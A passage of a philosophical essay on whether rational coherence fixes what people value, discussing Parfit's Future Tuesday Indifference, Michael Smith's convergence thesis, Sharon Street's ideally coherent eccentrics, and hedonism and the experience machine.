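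Suppose he can have an operation next Tuesday that would cause 10 units of pain, or one next Wednesday that would cause 1. On Monday, he assigns them utilities of 0 and −1. On Tuesday morning, he assigns them −10 and −1. A hospital could therefore charge him on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and charge him again on Tuesday to move it back to Wednesday. His preferences still satisfy the axioms on each day, because he can rank every lottery over the operations by expected utility. The same was true of the investor whose plans changed between Monday and Friday. If he foresaw the second charge, he would refuse to pay the first, or ask for an operation that he couldn't postpone.

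We can reach Parfit's verdict that the man is irrational even on Monday only by adding to the axioms a requirement that agents not care about differences that give them no reason to care. Broome's requirements of indifference have the same form.

This addition doesn't help the hedonist, because Parfit's man is already a hedonist. Parfit describes him as caring about the quality of his future experiences, with one strange exception. A conservationist who doesn't mind what loggers do on future Tuesdays would be equally arbitrary. If arbitrary exceptions are irrational, the man should care about all his pain and the conservationist about all the logging.

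The man who treats Tuesdays as special can give no explanation of why they are, but the conservationist can say a good deal about what is lost when someone cuts down a forest, and most of Rowland's respondents had something to say about why reality matters. A hedonist might think their explanations are bad and claim that preferring a true belief to a false one that feels the same is just as arbitrary as the man's preference. He would then have to argue about what is valuable, and couldn't simply point to an inconsistency.

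### Michael Smith and Sharon Street on convergence

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith holds that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational. A fully rational person knows all the relevant facts and has desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Suppose someone wants to save a particular forest, a particular reef and a particular colony of owls. She might notice that a general desire for wild places to survive would explain and support all three desires. Adopting it would make her desires more unified and give her a new desire to save a marsh she had never thought about.

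Smith's standard adds full information and unity to the axioms. Satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee unity, because unity depends on what the outcomes have in common, and the axioms concern only how an agent ranks outcomes and lotteries over them. The man with the Tuesday exception does badly by this standard because his concern for his own pain would be more unified without the exception. Smith also makes the much bolder claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He accepts that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

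His evidence is that moral argument has sometimes produced agreement, as it did about slavery, and that we can often blame the remaining disagreements on ignorance, self-interest or deference to authority. But the people who came to agree about slavery already shared many values, so we can't infer from their case what would happen between people who started with none in common.

In the forest example, the conservationist and the hedonist both know every relevant fact about their choices, and each has an aim we can state in a few words. Unity might give the mixed agent, which has two concerns, some reason to drop one, but dropping either would make its desires more unified. For the conservationist and the hedonist to converge, at least one would have to replace its unified set of desires with another, and neither unity nor information explains why it would.

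Sharon Street denies that they would have to converge. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values who have made no factual or logical mistake. Besides Parfit's man, her examples include a Caligula who aims at making others suffer, and John Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass. Street believes that what matters to a person depends on what follows from that person's own values and the facts. Her standard of coherence is also richer than the axioms, because it requires people to follow through on what their values imply and to give up values that conflict with their deeper ones. But it supplies no values of its own, so people who start with different values can still differ after meeting it.

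On this view, an ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, which is hard to accept. Street replies that philosophers describe such characters too briefly, so we fill in the gaps by imagining an ordinary human being who must be confused or ill. If we imagine in detail someone whose whole psychology supports the strange value, he begins to seem more like an alien than a person making a mistake. On her view, everyone else still has excellent reasons to stop him.

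Street's position seems better supported, at least as an account of what coherence can do by itself. Someone can reject her conclusion about Caligula by holding that some things are worth wanting whatever a person starts with. But that is a claim about value, and Smith needs something like it to get from unified desires to shared ones. Street can still allow that actual people would agree about a lot if they reflected, because they start out so much alike.

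If people did converge, the surveys give little reason to expect them to converge on hedonism. Most respondents initially preferred reality when pleasure was equal. Philosophers have had more practice at reflecting, but their answers don't seem to be much of a guide to where reflection leads. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löhr found that philosophers answered different versions of the machine inconsistently, and only slightly less so than other people. In later work, Smith argues that every ideal agent would want to help others exercise their rational capacities and not to interfere with them. These desires are about other people's lives, and an agent could be wrong about those lives without ever noticing.

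Even if everyone agreed on hedonism, they would want different things, since each person would want only their own pleasure. De Lazari-Radek and Singer instead want people to care about everyone's pleasure. An agent who did so would care about experiences she will never have, so her preferences would be world-directed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, she should stay out of the experience machine if she could persuade two other people to enter it instead.
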